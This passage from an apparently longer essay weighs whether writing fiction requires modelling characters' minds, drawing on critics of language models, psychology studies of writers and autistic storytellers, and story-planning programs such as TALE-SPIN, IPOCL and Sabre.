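In a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that making art requires a great many choices. A ten-thousand-word story involves roughly ten thousand, he wrote, while a hundred-word prompt contains perhaps a hundred, so the program has to make the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which produces bland prose, or imitate a particular writer, which produces derivative prose. Chiang also argued that using language requires an intention to communicate, which a model doesn't have.

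One reply to Chiang is that someone who prompts, rejects and rewrites for months also makes thousands of choices. Chiang allowed for this, but those choices make the art that person's and not the program's. Defenders of AI fiction can also argue that readers care whether the prose is good, not whether anybody chose the words. Chiang would reject that, and the disagreement is partly about what art is for. His prediction that the prose will be bland or derivative is easier to check.

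Neither Chiang nor Bender and Koller settle whether a model can keep track of what the niece knows. The steward's wish to keep the ledger unread is a character intention, distinct from the author's goal that he get away with it. A program with nothing to tell anyone might still never let the niece mention a ledger she hasn't seen, and a novelist with a great deal to say can make that mistake. If these critics are right, AI fiction is not a message from anybody, but that doesn't determine whether its characters' beliefs are consistent. Most of the remaining evidence is about that consistency.

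### Playing the author and the steward

A third view, between these two, is that a model is a kind of performer. In *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus compared GPT to physics because it works out how a text continues, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model continuing a romance novel, which it does by simulating a romance author and writing what that author would write. A model can also simulate Darth Vader, who will threaten the user. ChatGPT's helpful assistant is another such character, which the model usually simulates because it was trained on human ratings.

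In a related proposal published in *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan and two co-authors suggest describing chatbots as engaged in role play, so that one can say that a character lies or wants something without saying so of the model. One of their examples is twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may never settle on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

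Similarly, ten versions of the last chapter might give the steward ten different reasons for having stolen, all compatible with the earlier chapters. This does no harm in itself, since human novelists also discover motives late. But to plant a clue in chapter two, a writer has to decide what it points to. A model that writes out a plan first can make that decision in the plan and keep to it.

On this middle view, the pattern side is right that the wants on the page are not the model's own, and the author's voice may also be a performance. The other side is right that a convincing steward has to go on wanting what he wants throughout the performance, so something must keep his beliefs and aims in order. The view doesn't specify how thoroughly this is done. People use the word "simulation" both for a weather program that calculates how air moves and for an actor shaking a metal sheet offstage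 to make the noise of thunder. Calling the steward a simulation therefore leaves open whether the model works out what he would do or reproduces what stewards usually do.

The comparison with physics also fits some models better than others. The blog applied it to models that only predict text, and forecast that they would still have no goals however good they became. Developers have since trained models to pursue tasks for hours at a time, and for those models simulation is at best a partial description.

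### Four characters and ten facts

Plots that nobody has written before are the hardest test for the pattern view. Suppose a story has four characters and ten facts that matter, such as the thefts, the ledger and the forgery. Each character either knows or doesn't know each fact, so there are 40 yes-or-no entries and 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

No library comes close to covering these combinations. Roland and So cite a count of about 170,000 books in the training data of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, and roughly a third of them were fiction. If characters learn facts one at a time and never forget them, a story with this cast can pass through at most 41 combinations, from nobody knowing anything to everybody knowing everything. Even if all 57,000 or so works of fiction had exactly this cast and never overlapped, they would cover about one combination in 470,000. Later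 models were trained on more books, but not hundreds of thousands of times more. If we also count nested mental states, such as each character's opinion on whether each of the other three knows each fact, there are another 120 entries, and the number of combinations has 49 digits.

Bender and Koller similarly argue that if the octopus relied on memory, it would need infinitely many stored replies, because people keep finding new things to say.

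One answer is that most published plots use very few of the possibilities. A story with four characters and one secret has only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of who knows it, and the books in any large library cover those many times over. Propp gives this some support, since he found that storytellers were free to combine many elements but made little use of that freedom. But he studied only a hundred fairy tales. The claim is plausible for romances and thrillers, though his evidence doesn't cover them, and a novelist who wants to surprise readers has a reason to use combinations that other plots haven't.

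The other answer is that a pattern can be a general rule as well as a stored case. "People know what they have seen or been told" is such a rule, and it is enough to fill in most of the 40 entries for any plot. Defenders of the pattern view can keep it this way, but they then have to accept that a model that applies the rule correctly to the niece and the ledger is modelling her mind in the performance sense.

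So the trillion combinations rule out a writer that only looks up old scenes, but they don't show how general a model's patterns are. Many useful patterns are broader than a single scene but narrower than a fully general rule, such as "people who get a letter in a familiar hand believe it". A model relying on them would go wrong only in unusual stories, as it would with the crude marker of tears after the letter.

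### Where the views part

Those who think that fiction requires modelling minds, including those who argue from prediction, disagree with those who think that patterns suffice on at least five points that evidence can bear on:

1. **Whether the two skills come apart in people.** If some excellent novelists are poor at reading minds, then even human writers have other ways of producing good fiction. If the skills go together, practice at one may still have caused the other.
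2. **Whether explicit goals and beliefs improve stories.** Programmers can give a story-writing program a record of what each character wants and thinks. If patterns suffice, this should add little for a program that has already learned from enough stories.
3. **Whether AI fiction fails where minds matter.** The pattern view predicts good sentences and familiar scenes, with mistakes gathering around secrets, lies and misunderstandings. Gentle endings and mild villains are poorer evidence, since post-training may be to blame.
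4. **Whether models track beliefs.** Altered stories and a look inside the model can both help to settle this. Researchers can also change its representation of a character's belief and see whether the story changes too.
5. **Whether any of this carries over to real people.** A model might pass on every other point and still misread its users.

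## Whether human writers are better at reading minds than other people

If writing fiction depends on working out what other people believe and want, good fiction writers should be unusually good at this. *Do Fiction Writers Have Superior Perspective Taking Ability?* (Bischoff and Peskin, 2014) asked people how well members of various professions infer what others think and feel, and respondents rated fiction writers above average. The study then tested this ability in some writers.

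The researchers recruited sixty people in three groups of twenty, according to OnFiction, a blog on the psychology of fiction. The established writers had each published a book of fiction with an independent publisher. The intermediate writers were taking a fiction course, had published in a magazine or had self-published. The control group didn't write fiction.

Everyone took three tests. In the Mind in the Eyes test, they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four adjectives described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the second test, they watched 15 video clips of people interacting and answered a question about what was going on in each. The third test was most like the steward's letter. They read two short vignettes and judged whether statements about the characters' nested mental states were true or false.

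All the participants, including controls, also wrote a short story. *Interior Music* (Bischoff, 2013), a thesis that appears to describe the same research, reports that three experts scored the stories for quality, point of view and how transparent the characters were. Bischoff also recorded age, verbal intelligence, depression and how much fiction each person read, since any of these could hide or mimic a difference between the groups.

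The three groups did equally well on every test, and people who scored higher did not write better stories. The one partial exception in the thesis was that story quality and character transparency both rose with "cognitive complexity", which psychologists usually measure by counting the distinct qualities someone mentions when describing people they know. The groups did not differ in cognitive complexity either, and the measure does not directly test whether those descriptions are right.

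### Why the writers may not have stood out

With twenty people in each group, a comparison at the usual 5% significance threshold would detect an advantage of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. An advantage of that size would put the average established writer ahead of about 69% of the controls. Three independent tests would all miss it nearly three times in ten, and the chance was probably higher here because someone who is good at one of these tests is likely to be good at the others. An advantage of a full standard deviation would have shown up on any one test nearly nine times in ten. The result therefore counts against novelists being exceptional mind-readers, but they could still have a modest advantage.

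The tests may also have measured the wrong thing. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure* reports critics' objection that scores on the Eyes test rise with verbal intelligence, so the test may partly measure whether people know the adjectives. Even a perfect version would capture little of how a writer works out why the niece leaves. The writer has to consider what she has read, whom she trusts and what nobody has told her, none of which is visible in her eyes. The writer can also take a month to do this. The story scores have a similar weakness, because a story can be excellent without containing a secret or a misunderstanding, and the experts were not counting how often a character acted on something she could not have known.

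A test can also be so easy that good and excellent mind-readers get the same scores. This is most likely with the vignettes, since there were only two and anyone who guessed would get half the answers right.

Writing fiction may require only as much skill at reading minds as nearly all adults have. If so, even perfect tests would show no difference between writers and other people. Proofreaders, similarly, need to see the print clearly, but sharper eyesight than that doesn't help them catch more errors. Most children over six can say where the boy will look for his chocolate, and presumably all sixty participants could have done so. If that ability is enough for most plots, greater skill won't predict who becomes a novelist or who writes well.

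Or the two skills may be independent. Bischoff and Peskin suggest that perspective-taking is specific to its context, so somebody who does it well on the page may be no better at it with strangers. OnFiction adds that fiction writers tend to be preoccupied with negative emotions, no doubt their own, and to project themselves into their characters. If so, a novelist could write the steward by remembering their own fear of being found out, which wouldn't train them to read anybody else. Readers, by contrast, meet a wide range of characters and have to infer what they want. The blog uses this to explain why reading fiction seemed to improve perspective-taking when writing it did not. However, *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes* (Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-week randomised trial that found no new evidence of such a benefit from reading fiction, which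 makes that contrast less secure.

The study can't separate these explanations. The threshold and the weak tests both probably contributed, and neither would show that the sixty participants wrote their stories without modelling anyone's mind.

### Retelling a misunderstanding

A better way to look for a link is to study people whose scores vary more, with a test that asks for explanations. *Narrative abilities of autistic and non‐autistic adolescents* (Harvey, Spicer‐Cain and colleagues, 2024) covered 44 autistic and 54 non-autistic people aged 11 to 15 in this way. The two groups were similar in age, sex, language and non-verbal reasoning. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication, and many autistic people find theory-of-mind tests harder than other people do, though individuals vary widely in both groups.

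Each participant watched two films, three to four minutes long, and after each one said what had happened. The first was a cartoon without dialogue about a misunderstanding between two strangers. In the second, a boy arrived late for an English lesson and got into trouble. The researchers scored each account for structure, or how many story elements it included, such as the setting, a character's plan and the consequence. They also scored its coherence, including whether a listener could tell who was doing what, in what order and why.

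The researchers measured theory of mind, which they call mentalising, using five short written stories and five clips from a silent film. They asked questions such as why the men hid. An answer earned two points if it gave the right mental state and one if it was merely factual. Nobody scored the full 22, so the test was hard enough to show differences between people. Other tasks measured working memory, the ability to hold back a response, switching between rules and listing words quickly, which psychologists group as executive function. Any of these skills might help someone keep a story in order.

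The researchers then calculated how well each measure predicted the accounts after controlling for the others. In the table, 0.35 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on mentalising gave accounts that scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. A negative number means autistic participants scored lower.

| Score | Mentalising | Autism diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, cartoon | 0.35 | −0.22 |
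| Structure, classroom film | 0.35 | −0.39 |
| Coherence, cartoon | 0.31 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Coherence, classroom film | 0.32 | −0.17 (not significant) |

Mentalising predicted all four scores, and executive function predicted none. Scoring four points higher on the mentalising test was associated with scoring about 1.8 points higher, out of 26, for the structure of the cartoon account. Diagnosis still predicted structure after the researchers controlled for mentalising, and its coefficient was slightly larger than that of mentalising for the classroom film. Diagnosis did not reliably predict coherence.

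This is the best evidence here that mind-reading and storytelling abilities are related, but it is correlational, and some of the correlation may come from overlap between the two measures. In the mentalising test, participants had to explain what characters in stories and films were thinking. The structure score gave credit for mentioning characters' plans and reactions, so a participant who liked to explain behaviour by motives would do well on both.

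Retelling also differs from inventing. The cartoon supplied the events, the motives and the ending, and a teenager who missed why the strangers had misunderstood each other would give a poor account of it, however gifted a storyteller. Harvey and colleagues accept that mentalising may help people to understand the events as well as to describe them. Describing them is closer to a novelist's work, because the speaker has to judge what a listener who hasn't seen the cartoon needs to know, much as the writer of the steward's story has to keep track of what the reader knows.

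### Counting words for thoughts

Other researchers have looked for theory of mind in the words that autistic children use, with conflicting results. *Language in autism* (Schaeffer, Abd El-Raziq and colleagues, 2023) reviews some studies in which autistic children told stories much as other children did, and some studies in which they used less mental-state language and fewer words such as "because".

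Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in language ability. In *Syntactic and Story Structure Complexity*, Peristeri, Andreou and Tsimpli (2017) compared 30 Greek-speaking autistic children with a control group of 15. Strong language skills made up for the autistic children's difficulty in producing words for thoughts and feelings that draw on theory of mind, but even those with strong language told structurally simpler stories than the control group.

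Adornetti, Chiera and colleagues (2023), in *Defining the Characteristics of Story Production of Autistic Children*, found a similar split in 41 autistic and 41 non-autistic Italian children aged 7 to 11. The groups scored equally on a theory-of-mind test in which children matched a girl's situation to a facial expression. They then told a story from six drawings, in which a man climbs a tree to reach a bird's nest, falls and ends up in hospital. Both groups used about one mental-state word per story. But about 13% of the autistic children's utterances were off topic, repetitive or otherwise didn't fit the story, compared with 4% of the other children's. The autistic children also mentioned fewer events that the drawings didn't show, such as somebody calling the ambulance.

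If groups with equal theory of mind still differ in coherence, something else must affect coherence too. In both groups, working memory was related to more features of the stories than theory of mind was, which is hard to reconcile with Harvey and colleagues' finding that executive function predicted nothing. But the expression test covered only emotions, so the groups may have differed in reasoning about beliefs, which nobody measured. The researchers also note that only one event in the drawings lends itself to an explanation in terms of a character's mind.

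Drawings also give the child part of the plot. Adornetti and colleagues contrast their task with an earlier one that is much closer to writing fiction, in which Ferretti and colleagues showed 66 autistic children only the first or last picture of a story and asked them to imagine the rest. The autistic children's stories had fewer causal links and more errors of coherence than the comparison group's. The autistic children also did worse on tests of working memory and of imagining their own future, so their difficulty with the stories may not have come from a weakness in theory of mind.

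Autistic people can still write fiction. Helen Hoang, an American romance novelist, has written publicly about her autism diagnosis, and she is not the only autistic novelist. Averages over groups of schoolchildren are weak evidence about individual writers. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the autistic adolescents had mentalising scores from 6 to 20 and the others from 8 to 21, so the ranges overlapped almost completely. Autistic novelists may be good at reading minds, may reach the same results by more deliberate reasoning, or may know their readers' tastes very well.

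Autistic and non-autistic people may also misunderstand each other, an idea the sociologist Damian Milton named the "double empathy problem" in 2012. Non-autistic people can find autistic people hard to read too, but the standard tests mostly ask about non-autistic characters and treat non-autistic answers as correct. A low score may therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with non-autistic minds. In fiction, too, many readers may think an autistic character's actions lack a believable motive, even when an autistic writer has portrayed the character accurately.

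### Stories that children make up

Children who make up stories have to supply the characters' minds as well as the events. In the dissertation mentioned earlier, van Dijk collected 619 fantasy stories that 442 Dutch children aged 4 to 12 told aloud with others present. Van Dijk labelled how developed the characters' minds were in one story from each child. Characters with explicit thoughts and intentions ranked highest, and stories with such characters tended to use more complex language. In a closer study of 150 of the stories, older children more often used forms that give direct access to a character's thoughts, though children of every age used the simpler forms.

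This shows that children can invent characters with minds from an early age, and that doing so goes with richer language. It can't show that children who are better at reading minds tell better stories, because van Dijk inferred their theory of mind from the stories and did not compare it with a separate test. A child who tells a story about a monster eating everybody may understand what the villagers believe but prefer to talk about the monster. The labels can also miss what a story implies. Van Dijk found that when a character in one of these stories is "seen", it can mean he was caught doing something he wanted to keep secret. That involves at least two minds, but it was labelled only as perception, because no verb of thinking appeared.

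### Characters who act on their own

Many novelists say their characters do things the novelists had not planned. Taylor, Hodges and Kohányi interviewed 50 fiction writers, from professionals to people who had published nothing, and the blog OnFiction reports that all but four had experienced this to some degree. The published writers described it more often and in more detail. The blog also cites an analysis of interviews in *The Paris Review*, a literary magazine. Of 33 distinguished writers asked whether they made discoveries while writing, 30 said yes, and the discoveries included characters behaving unexpectedly.

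*'I've learned I need to treat my characters like people'* (Foxwell, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 181 writers who attended the Edinburgh International Book Festival in 2014 or 2018. Of these, 63% said they heard their characters' voices, and 61% said their characters sometimes acted of their own accord. One writer, rereading a scene, could almost hear the character object: "I just wouldn't do that, are you stupid?" Most of the writers whose characters acted of their own accord qualified the claim. Just over a quarter of all respondents said this independence began only once a story was under way, and 22% said it happened occasionally or in some unspecified way, while 13% described at least one character as fully independent.

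These percentages don't measure how common the experience is among writers. The festival had invited 1,486 guests, including illustrators and celebrities. Guests were told that the survey was about hearing and interacting with characters' voices, so people who found the idea silly had little reason to reply. The 111 who reported independent characters make up only 7% of those invited, and we don't know how the people who didn't reply would have answered.

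The reports are more useful as evidence about how writers work. Foxwell and colleagues suggest that a writer gradually gets to know a character, as one does a friend, until the writer can predict what the character would do without deliberate reasoning. The writer no longer notices making these predictions, so the character seems to make the decisions. This fits with characters often starting to seem independent partway through a book. It would also explain why many writers who reported this independence did not experience the character as a separate presence, and why several simply knew what a character would say.

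But a character can resist for other reasons. If three chapters have made the niece proud and quick-tempered, a scene in which she begs the steward to let her stay will feel wrong, and a writer might notice this just by comparing it with the earlier pages. A commenter on OnFiction's post pointed out that ideas also resist people working on mathematics or psychology, who don't usually conclude that the ideas have minds. Novelists also decide what their characters want, so an author who can predict what the niece will do may still be unable to predict what real people will do.

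Writers also work in different ways. Some of the Edinburgh respondents spoke to their characters, others acted out both sides of a conversation while making tea, and one thought of characters as "narrative constructions rather than real people". Another described them as sets of priorities and emotions to rework when the plot needed it. All of them were successful enough to be invited to a major festival, so a person can write professionally without feeling that characters have minds of their own. A writer who deliberately works out what each character wants is still modelling minds in the performance sense.

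### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The human evidence is least informative about whether writing fiction requires modelling other minds. Nearly all adults can understand that someone else holds a false belief, presumably including every writer in these studies, so none of the studies shows what fiction would look like without that ability. Bischoff and Peskin's result suggests only that writers don't need to be better at modelling minds than other people. It doesn't show that they write without doing it.

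It is easier to rule out the idea that reading minds well is enough to write good fiction. The controls read minds as well as the novelists did, and people with high scores on the tests did not write better stories. The Italian children also scored equally on a test of reading emotions but did not produce equally coherent stories. Writers also need language, memory, a sense of what to leave out and the patience to finish.

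Some evidence, mainly from Harvey and colleagues, supports the claim that modelling minds helps. That evidence comes from young people describing events they had just watched, and we don't yet know whether adults who invent their own events also benefit. Researchers could test this by asking writers of varying ability for a story involving deception, such as a forged letter, and counting the places where a character acts on knowledge she doesn't have. If people who reason better about beliefs make fewer of these mistakes, the ability helps at least with plots of this kind.

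Such a study would still compare people who all have some theory of mind. Story-writing programs allow a starker comparison, because researchers can compare the same program with and without a record of what its characters want or believe.

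## Story-writing programs with and without characters' goals and beliefs

People built story-writing programs decades before language models existed. They had to enter all of a program's information about its characters by hand, and could leave out the characters' goals or beliefs.

In the 1970s James Meehan, then a doctoral student at Yale, wrote TALE-SPIN, which told fables about animals with simple problems such as hunger or thirst. The program gave a character a problem and some ways of solving it, and the story was a record of the attempts. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 5.2* that the program stored each statement under whoever believed it, and true statements under the program itself. It could represent that Arthur Bear knows that George Bird thinks he is an idiot.

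TALE-SPIN's failures became more famous than its successes. In one, Henry Ant walks to the riverbank, where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, can't call for help and drowns. Bill doesn't save him because he doesn't know Henry is there, though the story makes him look heartless. At that stage, characters had to speak to let others know they had arrived. Meehan added a rule that characters notice when someone arrives, and Bill then rescued Henry.

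Representing characters' minds did not guarantee a good story, though. In a longer fable, Arthur is hungry and asks George where to find honey. George lies that there is a bee with a hive in a redwood tree. TALE-SPIN records the honey as something Arthur believes in, but doesn't add it to the story's world. Arthur walks to the tree, finds no bee, concludes that George lied and trusts him less. But he still believes that the bee exists somewhere, and he can only ask George, who cheats him again. Wardrip-Fruin points out that no character knew of any food for bears, so Arthur was bound to go hungry from the start. The program gave the animals quite sophisticated beliefs, but it had no way to guide the story towards an ending.

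### A wedding and a dead genie

*Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2014; first published in 2010) uses a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Each action has effects, and preconditions that must hold before it can happen. The planner works backwards from the story's ending. It picks part of the goal, adds an action that brings it about, then adds earlier actions to meet that action's preconditions, and so on until the starting situation supplies everything still needed. If one action would undo something another needs, the planner reorders them or tries something else.

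When a planner is used to write a story, its goal is the outcome the author wants, called the author goal. Suppose the author wants a princess locked in a tower and a king dead. The princess could kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. This plan is valid because each event is possible and the outcome is right, but she has no apparent reason to do either of these things. An ordinary planner uses characters only to reach the author goal, so even enemies seem to be working together.

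Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL (the Intent-based Partial Order Causal Link planner), adds a second kind of requirement. Whenever it adds a deliberate action, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It picks one of the action's effects as the thing the character was trying to achieve. This is the character intention.
2. It finds an earlier event that would give the character a reason to adopt that intention, or finds the reason in the starting situation.
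3. It looks at the character's earlier actions that made this one possible, and decides whether they were part of the same effort.
4. If any deliberate action still serves no intention when the plan is otherwise complete, it abandons the plan and backtracks.

Accidents and involuntary reactions, such as falling in love, are exempt.

To test the idea, Riedl and Young gave both planners a world loosely based on *Aladdin*, in which a dragon in the mountains has a magic lamp with a genie inside. The author goal was for King Jafar to be married to Jasmine and for the genie to be dead. The ordinary planner produced a story of ten events. The knight Aladdin travels to the mountains, kills the dragon, takes the lamp, travels home and gives it to the king. The king summons the genie, who casts a spell that makes Jasmine love him. Aladdin kills the genie. The king sees Jasmine and falls in love with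 her only after all this, and they marry.

In one story, nobody has asked Aladdin for a lamp. The genie makes Jasmine love a man who is not yet interested in her, and Aladdin then kills the genie for no stated reason.

IPOCL's story contains the same ten events and three more: the king orders Aladdin to fetch the lamp, the king commands the genie to make Jasmine love him, and the genie frightens Aladdin. Working backwards from the wedding explains the first two. A wedding takes two willing people, so the king and Jasmine each need a reason to marry. The king's is that he has fallen in love, which now has to happen before he starts scheming. Jasmine's is the genie's spell, which the genie casts because the king commands it. The king needs the lamp to command the genie, and Aladdin brings it to him because the king ordered him to and the designers had specified that Aladdin was loyal. The king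 gives both the order and the command because he wants to marry Jasmine.

The genie's death is less satisfying. IPOCL's explanation is that the genie looks threatening, so Aladdin wants it dead. The rule requires a reason for killing the genie but has no way to distinguish a good reason from a poor one.

Riedl and Young supplied most of the psychology. They wrote the rules that knights may adopt goals on a king's orders and that frightened people may want monsters dead. They also listed the goals they thought reasonable for each character and steered the planner, IPOCL, away from others, such as Jafar wanting Jasmine dead. With this help, IPOCL took about 12 hours to find a story and generated 1.86 million partial plans. Without the lists, it ran out of memory before finding one.

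### Whether readers could say why

Riedl and Young then asked whether readers understood the characters' motives better. They randomly assigned 32 computer science students from a game design course to read one of the two stories. A simple template turned both plans into prose, with sentences such as "Aladdin slays the dragon." The students rated possible answers to questions about motive from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). One question was why Aladdin killed the dragon, and one possible answer was that the king had ordered him to get the lamp.

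The researchers decided which answers should count as good using QUEST, an existing psychological model that uses a diagram of a story's events and goals to predict how readers will answer questions about the story. Readers of a story that makes motives clear should rate QUEST's good answers high and its poor answers low. On average, readers of the IPOCL story rated the good answers 3.20 and the poor answers 1.19, while readers of the ordinary planner's story rated them 2.99 and 1.30.

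Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and the statistical evidence for them is weak. Riedl and Young used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The result for poor answers met the usual 5% threshold, and the one for good answers just missed it (*p* < 0.0585). With two-tailed tests, both would have missed it. The study also compared only one pair of stories, and the IPOCL story was longer and stated several motives outright, including "King Jafar wants to marry Jasmine". Some students may have taken their answers directly from those sentences. Riedl and Young expected the same result without them, because people are good at inferring intentions.

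Readers infer motives so well that they partly made up for what the worse story left out. Ratings of its good answers varied widely, and Riedl and Young found that students tended to accept a motive if nothing in the text ruled it out. A reader can decide, for example, that Aladdin kills the dragon because knights kill dragons. As with the moving triangle, readers supply part of the character's mind themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence about the writer. The study is better evidence that events can fit together perfectly and still leave out the characters' reasons for acting, as the ordinary planner's story shows even without the ratings.

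### No character may waste a step

Haslum (2014), in a research note also titled *Narrative Planning*, showed that IPOCL's specialized algorithm was unnecessary, because one can restate the problem so that an unmodified, general-purpose planner has to produce motivated characters. The restatement also makes the rule about character intentions easier to see.

Haslum's version labels each deliberate action with the intention it serves and the effect the character wanted from it. Unless that effect is itself the character's goal, the same character must use it in a later action that serves the same intention. That later action may create another requirement of this kind, and the story can end only when all of them have been met. For example, Aladdin kills the dragon to fetch the lamp, so he must then make use of the dragon's death, which he does by taking the lamp from its body. He must then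 use the lamp, and giving it to the king achieves his goal. The king's order creates a requirement for the king, who must use the lamp once he gets it.

An ordinary planner solved the restated *Aladdin* problem in about 45 seconds. Adding three more actions and a few irrelevant objects raised the time to almost 30 minutes, so the method does not scale well. Still, it shows that a program can handle characters' motives by bookkeeping alone, with no component devoted to minds. Anyone who thinks modelling a mind must involve more than this has to say what else a plot needs. One answer is beliefs, which the planner did not have to track because every character in *Aladdin* knows the facts.

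These rules also exclude much ordinary fiction. Suppose the steward first tries to charm the niece into leaving the office papers to him, and she politely declines. No later action uses the attempt, so it breaks the rules and the planner rejects the story. Haslum notes that Riedl and Young's definition rules out characters whose efforts prove futile. Riedl and Young accept that this is a serious loss, especially for comedy and tragedy.

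### Plans that fail

Ware, Young and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level*, removed this restriction. (The fabula is the sequence of events in the story's world, as opposed to how the story presents them.) Their planner, CPOCL, can include steps that a character intends but never carries out. They define a conflict as a case where an obstacle thwarts a character's plan, or would have thwarted it if the obstacle had succeeded. The obstacle may be another character's plan, the same character's plan for another goal, or an accident.

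Their example is a Western. A snake bites Timmy, a rancher's son. His father, Hank, steals medicine from the general store, intending to ride home and cure him, but the sheriff comes after Hank and kills him in a shootout. The shopkeeper takes his medicine back. IPOCL's rule would not allow the theft, because it achieves nothing. CPOCL keeps "Hank heals Timmy" in the plan as a step that never happens, which explains why Hank stole the medicine.

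The steward's story needs the same device. The steward forges a letter because the niece plans to go through the papers on Monday, though she never does. A planner that includes only successful plans has to leave out her intention, and therefore his reason for the forgery.

To see whether this definition matches what people call conflict, Ware and colleagues asked 27 volunteers to list the conflicts in up to three short stories. The volunteers reported 486 conflicts and agreed with each other moderately well. The researchers counted a conflict as correct if enough volunteers reported it, and CPOCL identified all of these. It also found some that few readers noticed. For example, it counts the sheriff's plan to take back the medicine *at the store* as clashing with Hank's plan to ride home, because the sheriff couldn't take it from Hank there once Hank had left. Readers don't seem to think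 about actions in such mechanical detail.

The volunteers saw each character's current plan in a thought bubble. This was a sensible way to test the definition, but it means the study can't show that a reader of ordinary prose would have worked out the plans.

### What the forged letter requires

Characters with goals but no beliefs can behave very oddly. Haslum describes a second, looser way of restating the problem, in which characters form intentions step by step but never check whether their plans still make sense. For example, Aladdin sets out to kill the dragon for its lamp, but a thief steals the lamp while he is on his way. Aladdin still has to kill the dragon, because the story can't end while he has an unfulfilled intention.

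Shirvani, Ware and Farrell (2017), in *A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning*, represented a character's beliefs as a possible state of the story's world, which may differ from the actual one. Within that imagined state, the character can attribute further states to other people. The planner Sabre, which Ware and Siler (2021) describe in *Sabre*, uses this idea and sets no limit on how deeply beliefs can nest. It gives each character a utility function, a rule that scores situations by how much the character likes them. Sabre allows a deliberate action only if the character can imagine a sequence of events that:

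- starts with that action;
- is possible, given what the character believes;
- leads to a situation that the character would prefer;
- includes only actions that the people involved would have reason to take; and
- contains no unnecessary steps.

The sequence doesn't have to happen. A character with a false belief can act sensibly on it and fail.

To get the steward's story out of such a planner, a designer would have to enter something like this:

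1. The ledger is in the office, and the niece is the heir.
2. The niece believes that there is no ledger.
3. The steward scores a situation higher if nobody else can read the ledger. The niece scores living on the estate higher if she is the heir, and living elsewhere higher if she isn't.
4. A forged letter changes who its reader believes is the heir, but not who is.
5. A character can mention an object only if she believes that it exists.

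The second line is easy to forget. Sabre assumes that characters' initial beliefs are all correct unless the designer says otherwise, so without this line the niece would know about the ledger and could mention it from her carriage. The line is still slightly inaccurate, because in the story she has never thought about a ledger. Sabre can't leave a belief open, so the line has to make her believe that there isn't one.

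The planner can now test whether the steward has a reason to forge the letter. He can imagine writing it, the niece reading it and the niece leaving, after which the ledger is safe. But her departure is a deliberate action, so he also has to be able to expect it of her. The planner therefore needs to represent, in Sabre's notation,

b(steward, b(niece, heir ≠ niece)),

which means that the steward believes that the niece believes that she is not the heir. This describes the situation he imagines after she has read the letter. Judged by her own preferences, she would then rather leave, so he can count on it and the forgery makes sense. When she does leave, the planner checks her reasons again, this time using what she really believes.

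To produce this story, a planner has to track both goals and beliefs. If it tracks goals but makes every character omniscient, the niece knows that the letter is a forgery and has no reason to leave. The steward knows this, so he has no reason to write it, and there is no story. If the planner tracks beliefs but ignores goals, it can have the steward read the ledger to her, since he knows where it is and has no goal that would stop him. With goals and only one level of belief, a planner can explain why the niece leaves but not why the steward expected her to. The version in which she sees through the letter and pretends to be fooled needs a third level, because she has to believe that he believes that she believes the letter.

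Ware and Siler compared plans with and without characters' goals and beliefs in seven small story worlds. In each world, they generated every plan up to the length of the shortest story Sabre could find, then counted how many were acceptable under each condition. With goals alone, they found no acceptable plans in six of the seven worlds. With beliefs alone, they usually found too many. In a simplified version of TALE-SPIN's bear and bird world, Sabre has six solutions, but the planner without goals accepted 110 plans, none of them among those six.

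These counts use Sabre's own definition of an acceptable story, so they can't show that the definition is right. Ware and Siler say the counts don't prove Sabre better than earlier planners, which were built for other problems. The counts do show that goals and beliefs are not interchangeable, and that filtering a goals-only planner's output for plausible beliefs isn't enough, because that planner never produces the stories that depend on a false belief.

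### Readers and false beliefs

Reader studies support combining goals and beliefs, though the published summaries leave out many relevant details. In *Combining Intentionality and Belief*, Shirvani, Farrell and Ware (2018) compared how believable people found plans that met the requirement for goals, the requirement for beliefs, both or neither. Plans that met both made the most sense to readers. According to Ware and Siler, readers also noticed flaws when either was missing.

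*A Possible Worlds Model of Belief for State-Space Narrative Planning* (2017) tested its model of beliefs against a human audience's expectations and reports that the model met them. Slides on the paper give an accuracy of 100% for the version with nested beliefs, 49% for a version that falls back on a shared set of beliefs, and 44% for one with omniscient characters. The perfect score deserves some suspicion because it came after the researchers had reduced the noise in the data and updated the model. Still, the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. A gap is also to be expected, since omniscient characters can't behave sensibly in a story that depends on somebody being wrong.

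The same few researchers built most of these planners, devised many of the stories and ran the studies. Their stories are short and deliberately plain. Ware and colleagues used simple templates for their prose so that style would not influence readers. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but it leaves unclear how much a missing motive would bother readers who were enjoying the prose.

The evidence is strongest on what a plot needs. If a story depends on deception, its writer, human or program, has to take into account what each character wants and wrongly believes, because otherwise the central events have no explanation. Planners did this with a table of goals and beliefs and some rules for updating it, so they don't show that a writer needs any further insight into people. They also don't show where the table's contents can come from. Sabre and its designer together model a character's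 mind, but the designer supplies all the knowledge of people. For example, a person had to enter that a disinherited niece might be too proud to stay. Ware and Siler describe this burden on the designer as an unsolved problem.

### Language models with help

None of these planners had learned from stories, so they aren't a fair test of the pattern view. A fair test would compare the same language model with and without an explicit account of its characters.

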